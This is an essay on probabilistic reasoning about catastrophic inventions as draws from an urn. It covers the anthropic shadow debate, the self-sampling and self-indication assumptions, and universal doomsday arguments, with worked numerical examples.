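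If we are unsure of N, we can average over the possible sizes. On Broad's assumptions the chance of n safe draws is 1/(n + 1) whatever the size of the urn, so safe draws give us no reason to favour a large urn or a small one. Suppose we think 10,000 balls and a million balls are equally likely. After 1,000 safe draws, the probability of no black ball is 10 per cent for the smaller urn and 0.1 per cent for the larger, and the average is 5 per cent.

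If the urn grows while the record stays at 1,000 draws, Broad's figure falls toward zero, reaching 0.1 per cent at a million balls. Jeffreys's 99.9 per cent hardly changes, because his Bayes factor falls only from 1,112 toward 1,001. The Bayes factor against exactly 100 black balls drops from 39,800 to 1.1 at a million balls, and in a large enough urn a clean record is practically no evidence against any fixed number of black balls. Jeffreys's figure stays high only because his prior is spread evenly over the possible numbers of black balls, which makes a small number very unlikely in a vast urn. So his result for an endless urn concerns only the possibility that black balls make up a noticeable share of it.

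A run of safe draws is still some evidence against a fixed number of black balls in a growing urn if the number of draws grows in proportion to the urn. Broad (1944) considers a bag with m non-white counters and makes the number of draws k times the bag's size. As the bag grows without limit, the chance that every draw is white approaches e⁻ᵏᵐ. For one black ball and k = 0.1, this is 0.905. That is slightly above the 0.9 for drawing without replacement because his formula gives the black ball the same chance of turning up on every draw, as if each ball were put back.

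If the urn is endless, it can contain black balls even when their share is zero. Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate this with the prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, but their share of the numbers up to any limit shrinks toward zero as the limit rises. If we numbered the balls and painted every prime-numbered one black, the long-run share of black balls would be zero, but the vulnerable world hypothesis would still be true. To express the belief that there are no black balls, we have to give a positive probability to "every ball is safe" itself, not just to a black share of zero.

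### Page's objection: there may be only one trial

The economist Talbot Page raised a different objection to treating catastrophes as draws. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes him as saying that for some of them "there is only one 'trial.' Either the catastrophic hypothesis holds or it does not." The risk of a nuclear reactor melting down recurs every year that it runs. But the question of whether somebody could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery had an answer before anybody thought to ask it, so a probability for it measures our ignorance rather than how often something happens.

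The essay uses this point to argue against assuming a constant yearly risk of extinction. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, assumed a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which implies a 99.3 per cent chance that humanity dies out within 5,000 years. The essay calls this intuitively much too high, partly because some suspected dangers may not exist. For example, artificial superintelligence poses no danger if it is impossible to build.

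Page's point matters most when we project the risk of one draw over many. After 1,000 safe draws, Broad's prior gives a 1 in 1,002 chance that the next ball is black. If that were an independent risk on every draw, the chance of getting through the other 9,000 balls would be about 1 in 8,000. Broad's answer is 1 in 10. The two differ because the 1 in 1,002 is an average over urns that may be safe or dangerous, and each further safe draw would make it more likely that we have one of the safer ones. By the same reasoning, someone who gives the vulnerable world hypothesis a 10 per cent probability can't put the chance of ever drawing a black ball above 10 per cent, however long the drawing goes on. With an independent risk of 0.1 per cent per draw, that chance would exceed 10 per cent after 106 draws.

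This raises a doubt about how much we can learn about one invention from others, though it doesn't undermine Broad's or Jeffreys's calculation, because both treat the contents of the urn as fixed and unknown. Making a thousand harmless inventions doesn't test whether a bomb made from glass and a battery would work. In Broad's calculation, safe balls are evidence about the rest only because we don't know how many black balls there are. Suppose we instead give each ball a 1 in 10,000 chance of being black, whatever color the others are. After 1,000 safe draws, the chance that the next ball is black is still 1 in 10,000. The probability that all 10,000 balls are safe rises only from 37 to 41 per cent, because we now know that 1,000 of them are safe.

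Few people could defend a figure as exact as 1 in 10,000. If we are unsure of the figure, safe draws become evidence again, though mainly against the higher values.

Even where a risk does recur, a clean record may be too short to be useful. Page's *Keeping Score* (1979) discusses the Rasmussen report on nuclear safety, which put the chance of a catastrophic core meltdown at one in five billion per reactor year. Reactors had by then run for some hundreds of reactor years without one, and Page pointed out that this record is also consistent with a chance of one in a thousand. At that higher risk, for example, there would be a 61 per cent chance of going 500 reactor years without a meltdown. A clean record of that length would therefore favor the lower estimate by a Bayes factor of only about 1.6, and reaching 20 would take about 3,000 reactor years without a meltdown. Page added that we shouldn't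 want to wait for a long record anyway, because we need the estimate before a large program begins, to decide its size and safety features.

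## Does it matter that a fatal draw would have left nobody to record it?

Anyone alive to count the past draws will find that none was fatal, whatever the urn held. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that a record with no fatal draws provides no evidence about the risk of one.

The argument began with natural disasters. In a 2005 note in *Nature*, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that events capable of ending it are rare. If intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, all of them will find that their planet has lasted that long, even if something typically sterilizes a region of space every thousand years. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, made a similar case about asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and exploding stars. Scientists estimate these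 risks from how often such events have happened, so according to the paper they systematically underestimate the kinds that leave no observers. This claimed underestimate is now usually called the *anthropic shadow*.

### The fishing net and the firing squad

An *observation selection effect* is a distortion that arises because some outcomes could not have reached the person gathering the evidence. The standard example is a fishing net, which the philosopher John Leslie discussed in 1989. In the version in *The Beginning and the End* (2013), someone catches a fish and wants to know what else lives in the water. If the holes in the net are too big to hold a two-centimeter fish, the lack of such fish in the catch is no evidence that there are none. Astronomers have to allow for the same kind of effect, because at great distances they can see only the brightest objects, so average brightness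 seems to rise with distance.

Leslie also imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. Suppose the prisoner thought beforehand that there was one chance in 1,000 that the marksmen had secret orders to miss, and that a squad trying to kill him would miss completely only one time in a million. His survival multiplies the odds of secret orders by a million, so he should now be 99.9 per cent sure of them.

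The philosopher Elliott Sober denied that the prisoner may reason like this. A dead prisoner observes nothing, so a prisoner who observes anything is certain to observe that he is alive, whatever the marksmen's orders were. On this view the likelihoods are equal, and he learns nothing about the orders. Critics such as Jonathan Weisberg replied that Sober took the wrong facts as given. The prisoner's survival depended on the orders, so he can't assume it before weighing the evidence.

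The net seems to support the view that a clean record is worthless, and the firing squad seems to support the opposite. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, explains why they differ. In his version of the fishing story, Sarah has a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Once she knows about the holes, she learns nothing about small fish from the catch. The holes aren't evidence about small fish either, because we naturally assume that the net wasn't designed for this pond. But suppose Sarah knows that the maker designed the net to catch every fish in this pond. The big holes are then strong evidence that the pond has no small fish.

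Sarah could not have caught a small fish in either version, so that limitation can't be what makes her evidence worthless. The value of her evidence depends on whether the size of the holes has anything to do with the fish.

Thomas makes the same point with an example about diet. David seeks out ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is little or no evidence for the diet, because he would probably have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

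For inventions, the counterpart of the net's holes is the fact that people are still here after n draws. That fact depends partly on the urn, because people are less likely to survive n draws if the urn holds many fatal balls. Our situation therefore resembles the net designed for its pond, which supports the same conclusion as the firing squad. The ordinary net would be the right comparison only if somebody had been sure to be here whatever the urn held.

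### What survivors find in their past

The case for the anthropic shadow also rests on a calculation. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) used it to argue that Earth's past can't show whether our planet has been unusually lucky with catastrophes.

Take one stretch of time and one kind of catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption. The catastrophe happens with chance P, and if it happens, humans survive it with chance Q. There are three possible histories:

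- Nothing happens, with chance 1 − P.
- The catastrophe happens and people survive, with chance PQ.
- The catastrophe happens and kills everybody, with chance P(1 − Q).

Nobody looks back on the last of these. Among the histories that somebody does look back on, the share that contain a catastrophe is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

This is smaller than P unless survival is certain. Ćirković's example is an eruption at least as large as that of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, with P = 0.5 for each million years and Q = 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no such eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with survivors, and 50 of them, or one in eleven, have had an eruption. The true chance, one in two, is 5.5 times as high.

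In general, P is larger than the share that survivors find by a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q.

| Chance of surviving the catastrophe, Q | Factor if P = 0.5 | Factor if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 99.0 |
| Approaching 0 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The factor is larger for catastrophes that are rarer or deadlier. For a fatal draw, Q is zero, so no survivor has one in their past, whether P is one in a billion or 99 per cent. Ćirković wrote that the possibility of such events "completely destroys our confidence in predicting from past occurrences". He accused the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees of overlooking this in 1983, when they drew reassurance from the past about some people's fear that a particle accelerator could make the vacuum of space collapse. Such a collapse would be an accidental black ball.

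The arithmetic is right, and critics of the anthropic shadow accept it. They dispute what a survivor should conclude from it.

### Dividing by the chance of survival

Ćirković takes P as known and calculates what survivors will find. Survivors instead know what they found and want to estimate P, so they need the likelihood of their record under each value of P.

Suppose history consists of n periods, each with chance P of an eruption, and that k eruptions have happened, none of them fatal. The likelihood of this record is proportional to

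Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ.

The factor Qᵏ doesn't contain P, so it cancels when we compare different values of P. The best-fitting value is the observed frequency, k/n.

To get an anthropic shadow, we have to divide this likelihood by the chance that anybody survives all n periods, which is (1 − P + PQ)ⁿ. We divide because whoever asks the question must have survived, so we should consider only histories with survivors. A higher P makes survival less likely, so dividing raises the likelihood more for high values of P than for low ones. The best-fitting P is then larger than the observed frequency.

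If every black ball is fatal, the chance of surviving n draws equals the chance of n safe draws. Given survival, the probability of n safe draws is therefore 1 for any composition of the urn that allows survival. Five safe draws from the ten-ball urn had a likelihood of 1/2 if the urn held a black ball, and conditioning on survival changes this to 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 1. The Bayes factor falls from 2 to 1, so the player learns nothing about whether the urn holds a black ball.

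The table shows how much the result depends on this step, using the earlier example of 1,000 safe draws from 10,000 balls and assuming that all black balls are fatal.

| | Ordinary likelihood | Likelihood divided by chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Broad's prior: no black ball | 10 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| Broad's prior: next ball is black | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 2 |
| Jeffreys's prior: no black ball | 99.9 per cent | 53 per cent |
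| Jeffreys's prior: next ball is black | About 1 in a million | 24 per cent |

Jeffreys's figure rises slightly from 50 per cent only because the record rules out urns with more than 9,000 fatal balls, which could not have yielded 1,000 safe draws.

### Jack, Jill and the barking dog

Thomas argues that we should not divide. In his main example, Jack is the nth in a line of Earthlings, one per generation. An eruption occurs before each generation with unknown chance P, and Jack knows the chance Q of surviving one. He learns from the geological record that eruptions have happened with frequency f. Thomas says that if n is large, Jack should become confident that P is close to f, just as if he were estimating the bias of a coin. To show this, Thomas starts with a coin and changes the story one step at a time.

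Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how likely it is to land heads. Each time his dog, Gemma, sees heads, she has a known chance of barking, but this time she stays silent throughout. Jacob has counted the heads, so her silence adds nothing to what he knows about the coin's bias. If there were 20 heads, the chance that Gemma ignored all 20 is the same whatever the bias. Her silence would be informative if he hadn't counted, because silence is more likely when there are few heads. Jacob should estimate the bias from the frequency of heads.

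Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies Earth's geological record. For her, an eruption is like heads and a fatal eruption is like a bark. Unlike a bark in Jacob's case, a fatal eruption reduces the number of people who ever live, which could matter on some theories of how to reason about one's own place among observers. Thomas thinks that in ordinary situations we should match our confidence to the known chances and not let speculation about the number of observers interfere, though he admits this is bound to be controversial. If he is right, Jill too should put P close to the observed frequency.

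Unlike Jill, Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in Earth's past. But both can know the number of eruptions, the value of Q, and that Jack is the nth Earthling and Jill the nth Martian. The only thing left for Jack to learn is that he is Jack and not Jill. Thomas argues that, given this shared evidence, the two possibilities are equally likely whatever the value of P. Learning which one he is therefore can't change Jack's estimate of P.

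Thomas argues that Jack, like Jill, had to find out that there had been no fatal eruption. Jack could not infer this from his own existence until he had learned how eruptions work and that he is an Earthling. Before then, for all he knew, he was Jill.

A Martian who watched humanity draw a thousand balls would have seen a fatal draw if there had been one, so a record without one would clearly be evidence for her that the urn holds few fatal balls. If she radioed us her notes, they would contain nothing we didn't already know, and it would be strange if she could learn something from these facts that we can't.

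### Where the factor of 5.5 goes

Thomas thinks that those who find an anthropic shadow have used only half of the evidence. His reconstruction of the 5.5 illustrates this. If Q is 0.1 and P is 1/2, Ćirković's formula predicts that survivors will find eruptions in 1/11 of past periods. Suppose a survivor does find one eruption in 11 periods. Should the survivor then believe that P is 1/2, and not 1/11?

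The record favors 1/2 only if we take survival for granted. Among survivors, the chance of finding exactly one eruption is 39 per cent if P is 1/2 and 10 per cent if P is 1/11, a Bayes factor of 3.9. But survival is also evidence, and it favors 1/11. The chance that anybody lasts through all 11 periods is 39 per cent if P is 1/11 and 0.14 per cent if P is 1/2, a Bayes factor of 281. Together, the record and survival favor 1/11 by a factor of 72. Ignoring survival and treating the eruptions as independent events with probability P gives the same result.

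Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect, the error of judging a medical test without considering how common the disease is. A negative result is strong evidence against the disease, but a patient who was almost certain to have it before the test may still be more likely than not to have it. Likewise, the frequency of eruptions raises the survivor's estimate, but survival has already lowered that estimate a great deal.

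When Q is zero, supporters of the shadow are right that the absence of fatal draws adds no evidence once we know that people are here after n draws. But the presence of people favors urns with few fatal balls by exactly the factor we calculated for a clean record. Thomas also concedes that an observed frequency of zero is probably an underestimate, since no chance can be lower than zero. The same is true of the frequency of heads for a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row, even though nobody's survival depends on the coin.

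Thomas finds the same omission in two published estimates of natural risk. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's age of about 200,000 years to limit the yearly risk of natural extinction. Without correction, the likelihood of surviving that long is a million times higher if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is about 1 in 14,000. They worried that a species might need a long time before any of its members could study its past. If it took 200,000 years, the corrected likelihood would be 1 for every level of risk, and humanity's age would not be evidence about the risk. Thomas replies that if this is true, scientists have discovered that humanity had to survive 200,000 years before anyone could study its past, and that it did, which is good evidence that the risk is low.

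In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk of events such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in space that would destroy every planet it reached. To avoid relying on Earth's survival, they used the fact that our planet formed fairly late in the history of the universe. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that such events happen on average no more than once in 2.5 billion years. According to Thomas, the ordinary calculation from the age of the universe gives 4.5 billion years.

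### A sky that can turn green

In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford (2022) reached the same conclusion two years before Thomas, using a different comparison. On an imaginary planet, a catastrophe never kills anyone but sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue. On average, people under a blue sky will have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest, just as survivors do in Ćirković's formula. Yet they should not raise their estimate of the rate to correct for this, because a blue sky is also evidence of a low rate. Crisford shows that the two effects cancel exactly, so people who have counted the catastrophes can ignore the sky when estimating the rate.

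If the anthropic case is different, it must be because nobody could have observed the alternative. Crisford considers the rule that we should never be surprised to exist, and tests it with Russian roulette. You pick at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. By Bayes's rule, you should be 99.9 per cent sure you hold the safer gun. Under the rule about surprise, you have learned nothing about which gun you picked.

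Jonas Moss defended the proposed rule in a comment on the post. He distinguished a bird's-eye view, in which an outsider sees every history whether or not anyone survives, from a worm's-eye view, in which an observer sees only the histories with survivors. He argued that an observer with the worm's-eye view must divide by the chance of survival. He didn't find the result about the guns strange, and warned against trusting intuition on such problems.

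Crisford answered by adding a second round. A player who has learned nothing from surviving the first should be indifferent between keeping the same gun and switching, so a trivial bribe would be enough to make them switch. But a player who switches will face the dangerous gun in one of the two rounds and has about one chance in 1,000 of surviving both, compared with about one in two for a player who keeps the same gun. An outside bettor would back the player who keeps the gun. Similarly, Crisford argues that if catastrophes were known to be much more common on one of two planets, people whose own planet had a quiet past would be unwise to move to the other.

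Moss withdrew his argument, writing that it looked incoherent to take existence for granted when learning about the guns but not when deciding what to do next. In the worm's-eye view the sky is always blue, so there is no way to describe a risk that it will turn green tomorrow. He remained uneasy about "pretending we could have observed non-existence", but offered no other way to defend the anthropic shadow.

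The same incoherence appears with the urn. Before the first draw, somebody with Laplace's prior would say that if people survived 1,000 draws, the chance of surviving the next would be 1001/1002. If they then survived those draws and divided by the chance of survival, they would put the chance of surviving the next draw at 1/2, even though they had learned only that they survived, which their first estimate already assumed.

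### Would survivors make bad decisions?

Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper in a forum post also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, and some readers looked for a decision that would go wrong if people ignored the anthropic shadow. Will Howard proposed a game in which the player draws balls from a jar, puts each one back, and loses permanently if one is red. After an unknown number of rounds, the surviving players must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 per cent chance of losing. They have all seen only green balls, even if the jar is dangerous. Howard argued that they should therefore distrust what they have seen and stick to their initial beliefs.

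Lukas Finnveden replied that two people with the same beliefs about the next ball and the same preferences ought to choose alike, whether or not earlier red balls would have eliminated them. Howard then simulated the game and changed his mind. To see why, suppose that 1,000 players have jars with 2 per cent red balls and another 1,000 have jars with 30 per cent. After ten rounds, about 817 of the players with safer jars are left, and 28 of the others. A survivor who draws again has on average a 2.9 per cent chance of drawing red, well below 10 per cent. Their clean records mislead the 28, but about 29 times as many survivors have the safer jars.

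People sometimes say we can't count surviving the Cold War as evidence, because we would not be here if it had ended in extinction. In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Jessica Taylor applies a similar calculation to this case. She supposes that the Cold War had either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody, and that both were equally likely at first. The chances of survival are then 1 per cent and 90 per cent, so survivors should favor the lower risk by 90 to 1. Taylor gets this ratio under both of the leading theories of how to reason from one's own existence, and asks anyone who still believes in this "anthropic shadow" to spell out a theory that produces one.

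Another reader, the blogger Scott Alexander, asked how this fits with the usual explanation for why we live on a habitable planet. Most planets can't support life, but we aren't surprised to find ourselves on one that can, and we don't conclude that most planets are like it. Trammell agreed that Earth's long record is no reason to think other planets are hospitable, but replied that it is increasingly good evidence that this one is. By the same reasoning, a clean record of inventions would be evidence about our own urn, even if it is a poor guide to how other civilizations have fared.

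### When dividing would be right

Moss had also offered a case in which dividing seems obviously correct. Somebody outside the universe promises to show you a world with a blue sky and keeps generating worlds until there is one, so you were certain to see a blue sky. Crisford replied that our situation is very different if there is only one world, since nobody tries again if that world fails.

A guarantee of this kind makes the evidence worthless in some cases but not in all. Suppose a host tosses a coin once to choose between two ten-ball urns, one all white and one with a single black ball. The host will show you only a run of five white draws, and whenever a black ball comes out, the host refills the same urn and starts again. You will eventually see five white draws from either urn, so the chance that you are looking at the all-white one stays at 1/2.

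In another version, the host tosses the coin again before every attempt. Attempts with the all-white urn always succeed, and attempts with the other urn succeed half the time, so a successful run came from the all-white urn with probability 2/3, the same as with no host. A guaranteed run gives no evidence about the urn only if the new attempts use the same urn. For inventions, this would require something like many civilizations drawing from identical urns, so that some of them were almost certain to survive.

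## Does the answer depend on whether there are other civilizations?

The answer can depend on other civilizations if they draw from urns identical to ours. Whether our own record would then be worthless as evidence depends on how we should reason about which of the many observers we are, and philosophers have proposed rival rules for that.

### Two rules

*How to Select Observers* (Garisto 2020) illustrates the problem using a prison with a small cellblock, containing cells 1 and 2, and a large one, containing cells 1 to 6. Each cell holds one prisoner. A prisoner who doesn't know which block she is in finds the number 2 on her door. Each block has exactly one cell 2, so the chance that she is in the small block is 1/2. Suppose instead that a warden chooses a block at random, then chooses a random prisoner from it, who turns out to be in cell 2. He had a 1/2 chance of choosing the prisoner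 in cell 2 if he was in the small block and a 1/6 chance if he was in the large one. The small block is therefore three times as likely, and its probability is 3/4.

Philosophers disagree about the case in which the builders tossed a coin to decide which of the two blocks to build, and the prisoner knows that only one exists. She could use either calculation.

Under Bostrom's *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), we should reason as if we were chosen at random from all the actual observers in a *reference class*, the set of observers among whom we count as typical. If the class is everybody in the prison, SSA gives the small block a probability of 3/4, as in the warden's case. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), which Dennis Dieks introduced in 1992, we should favor hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in our situation they imply. Either block would hold one prisoner who finds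 a 2 on the door, so SIA gives 1/2. Bostrom used the name SIA for a supplement to SSA, but as *Self-Indication Assumption* notes, people now use it for the two combined.

### One civilization

Suppose that a coin toss decided whether humanity draws from urn A, which has no black ball, or urn B, where each draw has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal. People have made 100 draws, all safe. Urn A was certain to produce this record, and the chance that urn B would is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. By the ordinary update, the probability of urn B is

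0.366/(1 + 0.366) = 0.268,

or about 27 per cent.

SIA gives the same figure. If a civilization has a billion members after its 100th draw, the expected number of observers in our situation is a billion with urn A and 366 million with urn B, a ratio of 1 to 0.366.

SSA takes a little longer because it compares whole histories. Three are possible:

- The urn is A and people survive, with probability 0.5.
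- The urn is B and people survive, with probability 0.183.
- The urn is B and people die out, with probability 0.317.

Nobody in the third history has seen 100 safe draws, so we can rule it out. People who have seen 100 safe draws make up equal shares of the reference class in the other two histories, whether or not the class includes earlier generations. The probability of urn B is therefore 0.183/0.683, again 27 per cent. To get 50 per cent, we would have to give the third history's probability to the second, so that urn B kept its full half. This amounts to dividing by the chance of survival, which produced the shadow in the last section, and neither rule allows it here.

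### A million civilizations

Suppose that a million civilizations have each had time for 100 draws, and that a single coin toss decided whether they all got urn A or all got urn B. All million would still exist with urn A, compared with about 366,000 with urn B.

Under SIA, the answer doesn't depend on whether there are other civilizations. There are 0.366 times as many observers in our situation with urn B as with urn A, so the probability of urn B is still 27 per cent.

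Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people who live after their civilization's 100th draw, every member has a clean record, whichever urn the civilizations have. The likelihood of our record is then 1 for both urns, so the probability of urn B stays at 50 per cent.

Next, add the people who lived before the first draw, and assume that each civilization had as many of them as it has members after the 100th. With urn A, half of the class has 100 safe draws behind it. With urn B, a million early populations and 366,000 later ones belong to the class, so the share is 0.366/1.366, or 0.268. The probability of urn B is

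0.268/(0.5 + 0.268) = 0.349,

or about 35 per cent. The more early people we include, the closer SSA comes to the ordinary answer.

| Early people for each person at our stage | Share of the class at our stage, urn A | Share of the class at our stage, urn B | Probability of urn B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 50 per cent |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 46 per cent |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 35 per cent |
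| 9 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 28 per cent |

A few civilizations are enough to produce most of this effect. With the narrowest class, we learn only that urn B did not kill everybody everywhere. The probability of urn B is 27 per cent with one civilization, 37 per cent with two, 47 per cent with five and 49.7 per cent with ten.

### Local dangers and shared ones

The answer depends as much on there being a single coin toss as on the number of civilizations. If each civilization tosses its own coin, about 500,000 of them get urn A and all survive, while about 500,000 get urn B and about 183,000 of those survive. A random member of a surviving civilization then has a 27 per cent chance of having urn B. In this case both rules agree, and adding earlier people to the reference class makes no difference.

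Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin draw the same distinction for natural disasters in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. They argue from cosmology that the universe is infinite and that a finite region can have only finitely many histories, so every possible history happens infinitely often. They infer that there are infinitely many civilizations, some of them exactly like ours so far. They call an asteroid that happens to be heading for Earth a "particular doom", because it isn't evidence about asteroids elsewhere. If the process that forms solar systems usually leaves a great many asteroids, that is a "universal doom", which shortens the lives of civilizations in general. They conclude that reasoning from our place among observers can make only universal dooms look more likely.

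The danger from an invention can depend both on facts that are the same for every civilization and on facts that may differ between them. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on physics, so it is the same on every planet, but the share of a population that would use an easily made bomb might vary between species. So whether an easy method of mass destruction exists is mostly a question about shared danger, the kind for which other civilizations could matter.

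An anthropic shadow therefore makes a clean record worthless as evidence only if four conditions hold: there are several civilizations, they all share a danger, we use SSA instead of SIA, and the reference class includes only people who have come as far as we have. If any of these fails, safe draws are at least some evidence for urn A.

### Objections to the rules

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before they can run an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already favors the more populous theory by a trillion to one. Most people find this absurd. SIA would also make us almost certain, before anyone had looked, that there are a huge number of other civilizations.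 But having more civilizations multiplies the observers with urn A and with urn B equally, so it doesn't affect the 27 per cent. SIA favors urn A over urn B by a factor of 2.7, exactly as an ordinary update on our own survival would.

SSA has odd consequences too. Suppose only one person exists, and a million more will be created if a fair coin lands heads. If the reference class includes all people, she should be almost certain that the coin will land tails, because heads would make her the first of a million and one people, which is very unlikely under SSA. Limiting the class to people at her stage, before the toss, avoids this result.

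However, a narrow reference class can make good evidence useless. Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* discusses universes so vast that chance produces an observer with any given experience somewhere. Suppose one theory predicts that the radiation left over from the Big Bang is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and another predicts 3.1. In a vast enough universe, somebody measures 2.7 under either theory, if only because an instrument goes wrong. If our reference class contains only people who measured 2.7, both theories predict our measurement with certainty, so astronomers could not tell which is right.

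The class behind the shadow comes close to this, because when every black ball is fatal, "people who live after the 100th draw" and "people whose first 100 draws were safe" are the same people. A defender can say that the class is defined by a stage of history and not by the evidence, but it is unclear how to match stages across species. Counting inventions, years since the planet formed or years since language began would each give a different class.

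Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, denies that having several reference classes is a problem. He imagines people who know only how many others were born south of them. Someone born in Scotland can rank himself among Scots, Britons or Europeans, and each rank gives a reasonable estimate of how many members of that group were born further north. But those estimates are for three different questions, while the classes in the table above give probabilities from 28 to 50 per cent for the same question, whether the civilizations have urn A or urn B.

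Thomas would rather match his confidence to known chances than follow either rule. He imagines that Jacob, the coin flipper from the last section, has forgotten who he is and thinks the world contains either 10 people or 100. Learning that he is Jacob favors the smaller world by a factor of ten, because his chance of being Jacob was 1 in 10 there and 1 in 100 in the larger one. If the coin affects how many people exist, this also changes how likely heads seems to him. So Jacob can match his confidence to the coin's known chances before he learns who he is or afterwards, but he can't do both unless something like SIA offsets the shift toward the smaller world.

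Thomas chooses afterwards, because forgetting who you are is bizarre and flipping a coin is ordinary. On his view, we know which civilization is ours, and it had a 0.366 chance of getting this far if the urn is B. The probability of urn B is then 27 per cent, however many other civilizations there are. I find this more convincing than choosing a reference class to fit our own stage, though it is a choice of starting point rather than a proof.

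Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, takes as evidence that somebody with exactly our memories exists, without assuming that we are random observers. In a universe of moderate size, the chance that such a person exists is nearly proportional to the number of civilizations at our stage, so the probability of urn B is again 27 per cent. In an infinite universe like the one Knobe and colleagues describe, such a person is certain to exist with either urn, and the probability returns to 50 per cent.

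### Universal doomsday

The reference classes so far have left out people who live later than we do. Including them can make never having drawn a black ball evidence that the urn is dangerous. Suppose that the million civilizations keep drawing, and that any that survive 1,000 draws spread through their galaxies and have 1,000 times as many members as before. Suppose also that the reference class includes these people, along with equal numbers from each civilization before its first draw and, if it survives, after its 100th, which is our stage. With urn A, people at our stage are 1 in 1,002 of the class. With urn B, only about 43 civilizations survive 1,000 draws, so people at our stage make up 26 per cent. Being at our stage therefore favors urn B by a factor of 260 and raises its probability to 99.6 per cent.

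The *doomsday argument*, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed, applies the same reasoning to humanity alone. Suppose humanity is equally likely to die out early or to last long enough to have a million times as many members. If we are random humans, we were certain to be among the early ones in the first case and had one chance in a million of being this early in the second. On that assumption, the probability of a long future falls from one half to about one in a million.

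Knobe and colleagues show that this conclusion doesn't hold if there are other civilizations. Long-lived and short-lived civilizations have the same number of early members, so if half of all civilizations last long, half of all early people live in a long-lived one. Our chance of a long future is then the share of civilizations that have one.

But we don't know that share, and our early position is evidence about it. Let f be the share of long-lived civilizations, and let each of them have R times as many members as a short-lived one. The chance that a random observer lives as early as we do is

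1/(1 + f(R − 1)).

If R is a million, this is about 1 in 500,000 when half of all civilizations last long, and about 1 in 2 when only one in a million does. Our being early therefore favors the second case by a factor of 250,000. Knobe and colleagues call this the "universal doomsday" argument because it concerns civilizations in general rather than ours in particular.

The argument assumes that there are many civilizations whose fates can differ, that the long-lived ones are vastly more populous than the rest, and that the reference class includes their later members. It also requires rejecting SIA, which would favor universes with many long-lived civilizations by exactly enough to cancel the effect. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin work out the consequences of these premises in *Universal Doomsday* (2013), although they disagree with one another about SIA.

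They first assume that f is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. Our chance of a long future is then about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of R, which is 7 per cent when R is a million and 5 per cent when R is a billion, compared with 50 per cent without the argument. If we assumed instead that all civilizations share the same fate, so that f is either 0 or 1, our chance would be one in a million, as in the traditional argument.

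Other priors give very different answers. One assumes that a civilization must survive several independent dangers, each with its own unknown survival rate. Gerig and colleagues also consider an unknown number of dangers, each of which half of all civilizations survive. The table applies their formulas with R set to one billion.

| Prior | Chance of a long future before the argument | Chance afterwards |
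|---|---|---|
| One danger, every survival rate equally likely | 50 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Two such dangers | 25 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Five such dangers | 3 per cent | 0.003 per cent |
| Unknown number, with a chance that falls off very steeply for large numbers | 37 per cent | About 2 per cent |
| Unknown number, with a chance that falls off more slowly | 40 per cent | 0.0004 per cent |

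The last two priors both average about three dangers and start from almost the same chance of a long future, but their answers differ by a factor of about 5,000. The answers differ because the steeper prior gives a 0.6 per cent chance of ten or more dangers, while the other gives nearly 6 per cent. With that many dangers, hardly any civilization lasts, and the argument greatly increases the weight of such possibilities. Gerig and colleagues point out that if we thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that only a billionth of civilizations last long, our own chance could be no better than one in a thousand. Nobody has evidence that could fix probabilities this small, so the result mostly reflects how much weight we gave beforehand to the bleakest possibilities.

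It is disputed whether everyone who rejects SIA must accept some doomsday argument. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every other view leads to the traditional version and to some stranger conclusions. Garisto calls SIA a "kludge factor", but he finds a doomsday effect only under assumptions he considers somewhat unreasonable. He thinks the right method depends on whether all the worlds under consideration exist. If worlds with urn A and worlds with urn B both exist, and there were equal numbers of each to begin with, a random observer at our stage has a 27 per cent chance of being in a world with urn B. If only one kind exists, our situation is like that of the warden, who picks a block before he picks a prisoner.

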